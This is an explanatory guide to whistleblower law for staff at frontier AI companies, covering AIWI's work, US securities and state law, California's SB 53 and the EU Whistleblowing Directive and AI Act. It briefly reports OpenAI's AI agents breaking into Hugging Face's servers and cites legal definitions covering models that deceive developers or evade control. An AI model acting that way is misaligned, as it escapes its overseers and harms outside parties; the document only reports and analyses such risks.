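# The AI Whistleblower Initiative's guides to whistleblower rights for AI staff in the US, EU and UK

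## What the guides are and how whistleblower law works

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who might stop it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have laws that forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers. Legislators wrote most of those laws for industries with familiar risks, and they fit artificial intelligence poorly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a small non-profit in Berlin, publishes guides to these laws for people at "frontier" AI companies, which build the most capable systems.

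Karl Koch, a former management consultant and software entrepreneur, founded AIWI in early 2024 with Maximilian Nebl, who runs its technology. They called it OAISIS until July 2025. It operates under Whistleblower Netzwerk, an older German non-profit that supports whistleblowers of all kinds. Koch explained the founding idea in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Companies in a race can cooperate on safety only if each can believe what the others say about their speed and precautions, he said, and insiders who are free to speak make those statements easier to check. He thinks a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems.

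AIWI's first service, Third Opinion, opened in December 2024 for insiders who are not yet sure that they have seen anything wrong. The insider sends a question through an anonymous, encrypted tool, leaving out confidential information and even the employer's name. AIWI helps to clarify the question, puts it to independent experts and passes back their answers. The launch announcement, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), explains that the service is needed because asking friends or outside experts directly can be unsafe. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* promises that if insiders are still worried after getting the answers, AIWI will introduce them to specialist lawyers and help them find funding.

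AIWI (2025) also called on AI companies in July 2025 to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done by then. The Information reported that one unnamed company replied with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI campaigns for stronger laws too, so its guides are an advocate's work, and their praise and complaints are best read with that in mind.

### The Kokotajlo case and the "Right to Warn" letter

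Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. By refusing, he risked losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which the press put at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes what followed. In May, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such terms, which also forbade them to mention that the terms existed. OpenAI then told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it promised to drop the clauses.

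On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to create anonymous reporting processes, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal because nobody had yet regulated them.

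That complaint bears on AIWI's own case for whistleblowing. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that AI changes too fast for outsiders to follow, so employees will spot risks well before regulators do. Abra Ganz is a policy researcher affiliated with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. As evidence, they cite research in other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. But fraud is a crime by definition, so the figures show how well whistleblowing works when an insider can point to a broken law, which the letter's signatories could not do.

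### What AI staff told AIWI in 2025

AIWI surveyed staff at frontier AI companies in 2025 without collecting their names. Koch's team made a separate link for each company and shared the links through its own network, then publicly called for responses.

Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch said on the podcast that about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and that more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch added that about 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know of it or where to find it. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent who expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences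 rather than overt retaliation like termination".

AIWI does not appear to have published a sample size. Neither its campaign page nor the article with the 100% figure gives one, so "every respondent" could mean a dozen people. Koch said the finding that junior staff felt surer of their judgement than senior staff might be partly due to a small sample. Recruitment may also have skewed the results, because people who know AIWI or answer a call about whistleblowing are probably warier than their colleagues. The survey is decent evidence that these worries exist inside the companies, but weak evidence of how common they are. AIWI has since prepared a second survey with Coventry University and promised a report. The new survey includes questions that only real insiders should be able to answer.

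### The guides, by jurisdiction

The guides are a mixed lot, and several of them are for lawmakers more than for staff.

The two pieces on the European Union are the most practical. Koivula and Koch wrote a web explainer in 2025 on how the EU's whistleblowing directive applies to its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, hosts the page, and Santeri Koivula was a fellow there. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) is an unsigned commentary of 24 November on a reporting channel the EU's AI regulator had just opened. AIWI discloses that it had advised the regulator on the channel's policies.

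AIWI's main state-level subject in the United States is SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* commented on the text when it was still a bill. Ganz and Koch's November 2025 article is an opinion piece for the publication Transformer. They also wrote a longer legal commentary, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. AIWI dates the commentary June 2026, though its account of which companies the law covers dates from January.

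Two more US documents came out in July 2026. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, by Ganz and Koch, is a nine-page guide for anyone drafting a statute. The other is a policy analysis that suggests amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress. AIWI's *Publications* credits it to Mark Gitau, Raqda Sayidali, Koch and Ganz. *Publications* also lists a database of 22 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous, which AIWI built with the charity Blueprint for Free Speech.

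British staff get the least guidance. AIWI's site announces a map of disclosure law in all three jurisdictions, *Mapping the legal terrain for AI insiders (US / UK / EU)*, but in June 2026 the page held only a one-sentence description. The map is not among the newest entries in AIWI's publications list of July 2026. AIWI's page for *Whistleblowing and the EU AI Act* also held only a one-sentence description in June.

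### Five questions that decide whether a law protects someone

Suppose a safety tester finds that a model due for release gives real help in making a pathogen, and her managers release it anyway. No law clearly forbids this. Whether a whistleblower law protects her if she speaks up depends on what she reported, who she is, whom she told, what she must prove and what she can win.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects, and a law's material scope is the range of subjects such a report may concern. Material scope is the tester's biggest obstacle, because many statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking and she cannot name a law that was broken. A court could believe everything she says about the pathogen and still find that she has no claim, because the release was lawful. Other statutes also cover danger to the public. Ganz and Koch prefer New York's, which covers a substantial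 and specific danger to public health or safety. Under such a statute, she would have to show a danger but not that the release was illegal.

Lawyers can sometimes find a broken law where the insider saw none. Koch suggests that a company may commit securities fraud if it tells investors that it follows its safety policy and then does not. He also describes a Google employee who lost their job after complaining internally about research misconduct. The employee had happened to use the word "fraud" in some of the emails, which gave reasonable cause to believe in a crime, so whistleblower protection applied. Google tried and failed to have the case thrown out, then settled. The tester's protection therefore depends largely on whether her company made promises about dangerous models, and to whom. In the discussion under *Call on AI Companies* (2025), the post that launched AIWI's campaign, a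 reply from AIWI's side explains that the law would not protect a report that showed only a breach of an internal safety policy, unless the company had given staff rights they could enforce in court.

Protection depends just as much on who the whistleblower is. Whistleblower laws nearly always cover employees, but they often exclude contractors, former staff and outside evaluators. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was an OpenAI customer who volunteered to test GPT-4 in late 2022. He took his doubts about the company's safety measures to a board member, and OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. A law covering only employees would probably not have protected him. Even testers who are employees may lack protection, because finding dangers is their job. Lawyers call concerns raised as part of ordinary work "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn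 that where a statute does not expressly cover duty speech, an employer can argue that a tester was "merely doing their job" and made no protected disclosure.

She can take her concern to her employer (internal disclosure), to an authority (external disclosure), or to the press or public (public disclosure). A law may protect one kind and not another. According to AIWI's campaign page, about three-quarters of those who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had first tried to fix the problem within their organisations. Koch says that American law hardly protects public disclosure, while EU law allows it under conditions. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, an explainer of US law, defines public disclosure as disclosure to anyone outside both the company and the relevant government bodies, which would include a tester showing her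 results to a friend at a university.

Suppose the company then dismisses her. Dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done because of a protected disclosure is retaliation, and she has to connect the harm to the report. She rarely has to show that she was right about the model, since most of these laws ask only for a reasonable belief. The connection is harder, because employers seldom write down that they are punishing someone. The contributing-factor test eases her task in two steps:

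1. She shows that her report more likely than not played some part in the decision to dismiss her.
2. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence (a higher standard), that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

If her manager mentioned the pathogen report in a bad performance review, she has probably passed the first step, even if the review also contained fair criticism. Under a stricter rule that required the report to be the decisive reason, that criticism might defeat her claim.

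If the tester wins, the usual remedies are her job back, lost wages, damages and legal fees. Courts sometimes also order a halt to the retaliation while the case runs. Pay at AI companies makes the sums unusual. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity. Foreign staff in the US may lose their visas along with their jobs, which makes it hard to stay and pursue a case. These remedies address only the harm to the tester. Withdrawing the model requires an authority with the power to act, and Ganz and Koch call such an authority equally important.

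A contract can be an obstacle even when all five answers favour her. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that companies can neutralise a whistleblower statute with broad nondisclosure agreements unless the statute makes them unenforceable.

### Why AIWI sends readers to a lawyer first

AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before they report anything, even to a manager. Several of the answers above depend on choices insiders can't undo, such as how they word the first email or the order in which they approach people. Koch gives the example of the SEC, which pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Someone who goes to the press first may keep the protection but lose the payment, because the information is no longer new. Insiders also tend not to notice when they start to need legal advice. A researcher who takes a disagreement with a manager one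 level up thinks of it as normal work, but may already be exposed to retaliation. AIWI adds that the right path depends on what the person has signed and what they have already raised, which a specialist can assess before anyone at the company notices.

A further reason is legal privilege, which stops an opponent from obtaining what a client tells a lawyer. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* notes that a lawyer can bring in technical experts under the same privilege. The tester could then discuss the pathogen results in detail, whereas Third Opinion would have her leave out anything confidential.

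Whistleblowers may not have to pay for legal help themselves. AIWI says legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, but in November 2025 it listed three organisations that offer free counsel and grants. All three will talk to someone who has not yet reported anything, and the first conversation can be anonymous. LASST runs a fund specifically for AI safety whistleblowers that covers only legal expenses. Psst.org and The Signals Network can also help with living costs during proceedings, mental health care, security and a change of career. Psst.org also lets people deposit a concern in an online "safe", and can match it with similar ones so that several insiders come forward together. AIWI's Contact Hub lists more lawyers and support groups, with the countries they cover and how they charge.

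Each organisation may turn down any case. LASST takes only legal issues based in the United States, so a tester in London or Berlin would start with one of the other two.

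## What US federal and state law protects

No federal statute specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for individual industries, including aviation, railways, food, mining and nuclear power, but not yet for AI. AI staff therefore rely on laws about securities fraud or on the law of the state where they work.

### Federal securities law

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) covers employees of publicly traded companies and, in some cases, employees of their contractors. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that the section forbids retaliation against people who tell a supervisor or the government about suspected breaches of securities law or SEC rules, or about bank, mail, wire or shareholder fraud. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the contributing-factor test applies.

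The Dodd-Frank Act (2010) also covers private companies, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), rejecting the claim of a manager who had complained only inside his company. People who report to the SEC can win double back pay if their employer retaliates. They can also receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects if their information is original and the penalties exceed $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts the total awarded since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion.

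SEC Rule 21F-17 bars any company, listed or not, from acting to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their agreements broke this rule by making staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

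None of these laws protects staff for reporting danger alone. To be protected, the tester from the previous section, who found that a model helps in making a pathogen, would have to report that her company deceived its investors. Breaking a public promise to hold back such a model might count as deception, and the 2024 complaint made that kind of argument about OpenAI's safety commitments. But *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* points out that a company that had promised nothing could release the same model, and its staff would have no fraud to report. The tester needs a reasonable belief that the company misled investors, and it is much safer for her to state that belief in writing, because an email that warns only about the pathogen may not be protected, even if it is accurate.

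Whether a whistleblower must go to the SEC to get federal protection depends on whether her company is publicly listed. Google, Meta and Microsoft have long been public. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was due to list in June, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI was still preparing for an offering in August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

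Once a company goes public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff who report suspected fraud to a manager. Staff also have more company statements to check against the facts, because a public company must regularly describe its business and risks to shareholders. But if those filings plainly warn that the company's models might help someone build a weapon, a report that a model does so is poor evidence of fraud.

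Federal law also affects what the tester can safely hand over. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer. According to LawAI, the immunity applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the release was lawful, it would be safer for her to describe her findings without the technical secrets behind them.

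### General whistleblower laws in the states

California law matters most, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a federal, state or local law or regulation, and who reports it to a government agency, a boss or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover contractors or reports to the press. On its own, the section would not help the tester, because no law forbade the release.

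California's SB 497, in force since January 2024, makes it easier for employees to show that they were punished for reporting. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer must give a legitimate reason for the punishment. An employee punished later can still bring a claim, but without the presumption. The presumption applies only to reports that the statute covers.

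New York's general statute would protect the tester for reporting the danger itself, and it covers contractors. She would normally have to try to alert her company before going to an authority. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, added no whistleblower protection when the governor signed it in December 2025, so AI staff there rely on the general statute. Illinois has a similar standard for reports of danger, which requires only a good-faith belief. The New York and Illinois statutes would each protect her better than section 1102.5, but only if she worked in that state.

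Elsewhere, staff may have to rely on judge-made law. Forty-four states forbid dismissals that offend public policy, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, but courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. The tester may therefore still be unprotected if what she reports doesn't violate a statute.

### SB 53 step by step

California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the whole text.

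The law binds "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large" and have extra duties. In their commentary for LawAI, Ganz and Koch listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Their list dates from January 2026 and is probably incomplete now, after a year of new models.

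Only a "covered employee" may report a danger, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or property loss, loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Ganz and Koch think the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, because those staff guard the weights. A stricter court might limit it to the safety team, or even to the part of the team that handles catastrophic risks. The tester should qualify under any of these readings, because her job is to look for catastrophic abilities.

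**What she may report.** The subject has to be a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

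- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The pathogen fits the first of these. The company could reply that the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere, because the law excludes such information. Unless that exclusion applies, the tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and it no longer matters whether the release was legal.

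She can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and Ganz and Koch warn that it may not include members of Congress. The list does not include journalists, outside safety groups or friends at universities. The company may not use a contract or policy to block a permitted report, and it must inform covered employees of their rights.

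Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The reporter gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, except anyone accused in a report. Using the channel requires only good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates. Ganz and Koch add that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, especially if few people have access to the channel.

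The contributing-factor test applies, including the company's burden to prove its defense by "clear and convincing" evidence. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation temporarily and can keep that order in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

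Damages are less certain. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* faults SB 53 for leaving out compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for suing. Ganz and Koch believe a whistleblower could claim damages under the ordinary Labor Code rules. SB 53 gives this view some support, because it adds its remedies to those available under other state laws. However, it contains no 90-day presumption, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may be unable to rely on SB 497.

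### The same discovery on a product team

SB 53 also widened what every employee can report, which may matter more in practice than the new right to report danger. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Because these rules are California law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of them.

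Suppose the woman who found the pathogen problem builds product features and came across it by accident. Her position would be the same under New York's statute, as it is under federal securities law. In California she is probably no longer a covered employee, so she has to find a breach. Section 1102.5 protects her if the company's published framework rules out releasing such a model, or if the company told the public that the model could not give such help. If the framework allowed the release and the company was honest about it, neither California law protects her, even though the model is just as dangerous and she would be telling the same Attorney General. She should therefore read the framework before she writes to anyone.

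### The dispute over SB 53's limits

The law became narrower as it moved through the legislature. A draft that LawAI described in 2025 covered contractors as well as employees, but its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final text lowered to 50. Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, and that opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said just after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, but the records do not establish who asked for which cut.

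Ganz and Koch object most to the threshold. A risk of 49 deaths falls below it, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. New risks are also hard to quantify, so an employee may stay silent for fear of getting the estimate wrong. AIWI had asked legislators to protect good-faith reports even if the risk later proved to be below the threshold, but the legislators did not.

The three pathways also leave large gaps. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold imagined a company whose safety test showed that users could get its model to plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misdescribes the results. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the law at the time would protect an employee who told the government. SB 53 would still not protect a report of the danger itself if humans directed the attacks, or if the damage came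 to tens of millions of dollars, as in their example. The employee's best hope would be to show that the company had lied about following its safety framework.

In their Transformer article, Ganz and Koch complain that the law puts the burden on the wrong people. A company does not have to report a specific danger from a released model until harm has occurred, so any earlier warning depends on an employee willing to risk their career. It is also unclear what the warning would achieve. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, although the office has said it is hiring an AI expert. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the whistleblower's own lawsuit is a more serious threat than the fine.

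There is a case for drafting narrowly. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal secrets by hiring away each other's staff. Public disclosure could also teach criminals or hostile governments how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Ganz and Koch accept that safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports. Politics also mattered, because the governor had vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. LawAI thought SB 53 was clearly written to avoid controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic backed the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

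The argument about secrets is a good reason to keep journalists and rival companies off the list of recipients, but it only weakly supports excluding the product engineer, who would be giving the same information to the same official as the tester. Her exclusion makes more sense as a concession to get the bill passed.

### Two disputes from 2026

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in California state court in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he claims xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok, including that it might spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim left in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older laws.

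OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few details. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

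The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was a contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how, in July, its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. The other two accounts are in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune article by Koch (2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-authors treat the dismissals as evidence that AI companies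 cannot police themselves.

The three OpenAI cases look weak as whistleblowing cases on the public facts. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably should not be one. Bullock has reserved judgement on whether OpenAI acted rightly. SB 53 probably covers all three people as employees, but it does not protect disclosures to METR. Dodd-Frank would help only someone who had reported to the SEC, and Sarbanes-Oxley is unlikely to apply unless OpenAI has listed on a stock exchange since August.

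They would have a stronger case if they could show that they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. If one of them had told a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and that report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would bear the burden of justifying the dismissal. A report of lawbreaking made in the 90 days before the dismissal could also trigger the SB 497 presumption. The letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups does not help here, because they wrote it after losing their jobs.

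## What EU and UK law protects

The EU and the UK each have a general whistleblower law that covers every industry, so staff there don't have to rely on a statute about AI or investors. EU law protects reports that someone has broken certain EU rules, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. UK law also protects reports of danger when nobody has broken a rule, but it names no frontier AI regulator to receive them.

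### The Whistleblowing Directive

A directive is an EU law that tells member states what their own statutes must achieve. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, gave them until December 2021 to protect people who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch say that every member state had passed a law by July 2025. They cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several of those laws fell short on what people may report and on protection from retaliation. Whistleblowers sue under national law, so a valid claim can fail if that law is badly drafted.

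A worker's report must concern a breach in an area that the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health or data protection. For most areas, an annex names the EU laws covered. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, so a company that exploits a loophole may still be in breach. Workers may also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it.

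The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, volunteers, former staff, and job applicants who report something they learned during recruitment. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the whistleblower's report. A volunteer tester like Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI removed from its GPT-4 programme, would probably be covered if EU law governed the relationship.

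The Directive has no exception for reports that people make as part of their job, and it covers information acquired through any kind of work. But the internal reports it protects are those made under its rules on official reporting channels. A test result routinely emailed to a manager may not qualify, so a tester would be safer also sending her concern through the official channel.

In the EU, companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to confirm that they received a report and a further three months to tell the worker what they are doing about it. A worker can also report directly to a national authority, which has the same deadlines but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Each EU member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Anyone who reports anonymously and is later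 identified is still protected.

The rules on going to the press or public are stricter. The Directive protects a worker who has already reported to an authority, if no appropriate action followed within the deadline. It also protects a worker who reasonably believes the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible. A worker may also go public if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

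Koivula and Koch's explainer misleadingly tells readers that they can go public if they have reported "internally or externally" and the violation remains unaddressed. Under the Directive, a worker who has complained only to her employer must report to an authority before going public, unless she can show one of the dangers just described.

A private conversation with an outside safety organisation fits none of these routes, because the organisation is neither the employer nor an authority and the conversation does not make the information public. The Directive would therefore have done little to protect Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

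A worker who claims retaliation has to show only that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The worker has less to prove than under the American contributing-factor test, but the employer's burden is also lighter, since the Directive does not mention a "clear and convincing" standard.

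National law must also offer interim relief and full compensation, and no contract or arbitration clause can take these rights away. A worker may reveal confidential information if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a separate crime. Koivula and Koch advise photographing a work screen using a personal phone with its Wi-Fi off, because an employer might detect a screenshot.

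### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems and for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and keep the models secure. Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, says that the Whistleblowing Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements" of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

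The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the package, does not amend Article 87; the next article it amends after Article 77 is Article 95. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

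The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Until then, someone who reports that a recruitment tool lacks the required safeguards will usually not be reporting a breach of the Act. The delay matters much less to staff at frontier companies, because the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

National law is a bigger uncertainty. EU law generally does not let a worker enforce a directive directly against a private employer. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers but omits the AI Act, the worker would have to argue that Article 87 of the Act protects her anyway, because the Act is a regulation and applies without national legislation. That argument is reasonable, but she would have to test it in court at her own expense.

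In Ireland, the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 21 July, has a section on reporting infringements and protecting those who report them. The section takes effect only when a minister orders it. The Act's long title, which names the statutes it amends, does not mention the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, the country's main whistleblower law. Staff in other member states should check whether their own statute mentions the AI Act or covers EU law in general terms.

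### Did product-safety law already cover AI?

People who reported breaches of the AI Act before August 2026 have a harder time claiming protection. But AIWI argued in November 2025 that the Directive already protected them, because it covers product safety and the AI Act is a product-safety law.

The Directive's text does not support AIWI's view. It covers the product-safety laws listed in its annex. At the end of 2024, months after the AI Act entered into force, the annex did not list the Act, although legislators had added other new laws, including one on crypto-assets. The Commission also disagreed with AIWI. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke nondisclosure agreements to report breaches of the AI Act did not yet have legal protection from retaliation.

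AIWI could make a better argument from another clause, which covers breaches "relating to the internal market", the EU's single market, because the AI Act's stated aims include improving how that market works. But many other EU laws share that aim, and if the clause covered them all, the annex would have little purpose.

AIWI's narrower point that many breaches of the AI Act may also break older product-safety laws is sound. The AI Act leaves those laws in place, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An engineer who reported that an AI-controlled machine broke existing safety rules could have had protection all along. Those laws are much less likely to cover a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen.

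### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its reporting channel is for people with a professional connection to such a developer, or to an AI system the office supervises. They include current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members. Anyone else can complain about a system through a separate form, but the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires them to give their name.

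Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties.

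Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

AIWI calls the confidentiality commitments unprecedented for an EU-level body, but concedes that it cannot verify the protections in practice. It also advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so its judgment is not neutral. Even if the office keeps a whistleblower's identity confidential, its questions can help the company work out who reported. If the office asks about an experiment that only three people ran, the company can narrow its suspects to those three.

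The Omnibus gave the office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The office can act on what it learns by inspecting premises, demanding documents, imposing fines and taking a system off the market.

The Directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before the channel opened, had expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection.

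A California employee can use the channel too. AIWI suggests that she might value its confidentiality and expertise, and compares it with the SEC's programme, which in 2021 gave about 20% of its awards to people outside the United States. But AIWI says that EU protection from retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Koivula and Koch add that it covers people based in the EU on foreign contracts and people abroad on EU contracts. An employee working in California on an ordinary local contract would therefore not be protected.

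She may also lack protection at home. SB 53's list of permitted recipients does not mention foreign regulators, and protection through the SEC requires a separate report. She would be safer if she reported to the Attorney General first.

### The tester in Dublin

Suppose the tester who found that a model helps make a pathogen works in Dublin under an Irish contract, and her company releases the model in the EU in autumn 2026. She now has evidence that the company broke Article 55, which required it to mitigate the risk.

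She would have a weaker case before the release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. She would have to show that a breach was "very likely to occur", and an approved release date would help. If the company planned to use the model only internally, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether she would be protected.

Irish law gives her another way to qualify. The Protected Disclosures Act covers danger to any individual's health or safety, so she may have a claim even if the company complied with Article 55. The Act excludes matters that it is a worker's job to detect, but that exclusion does not apply when the problem is the employer's own act, which here was choosing to release the model.

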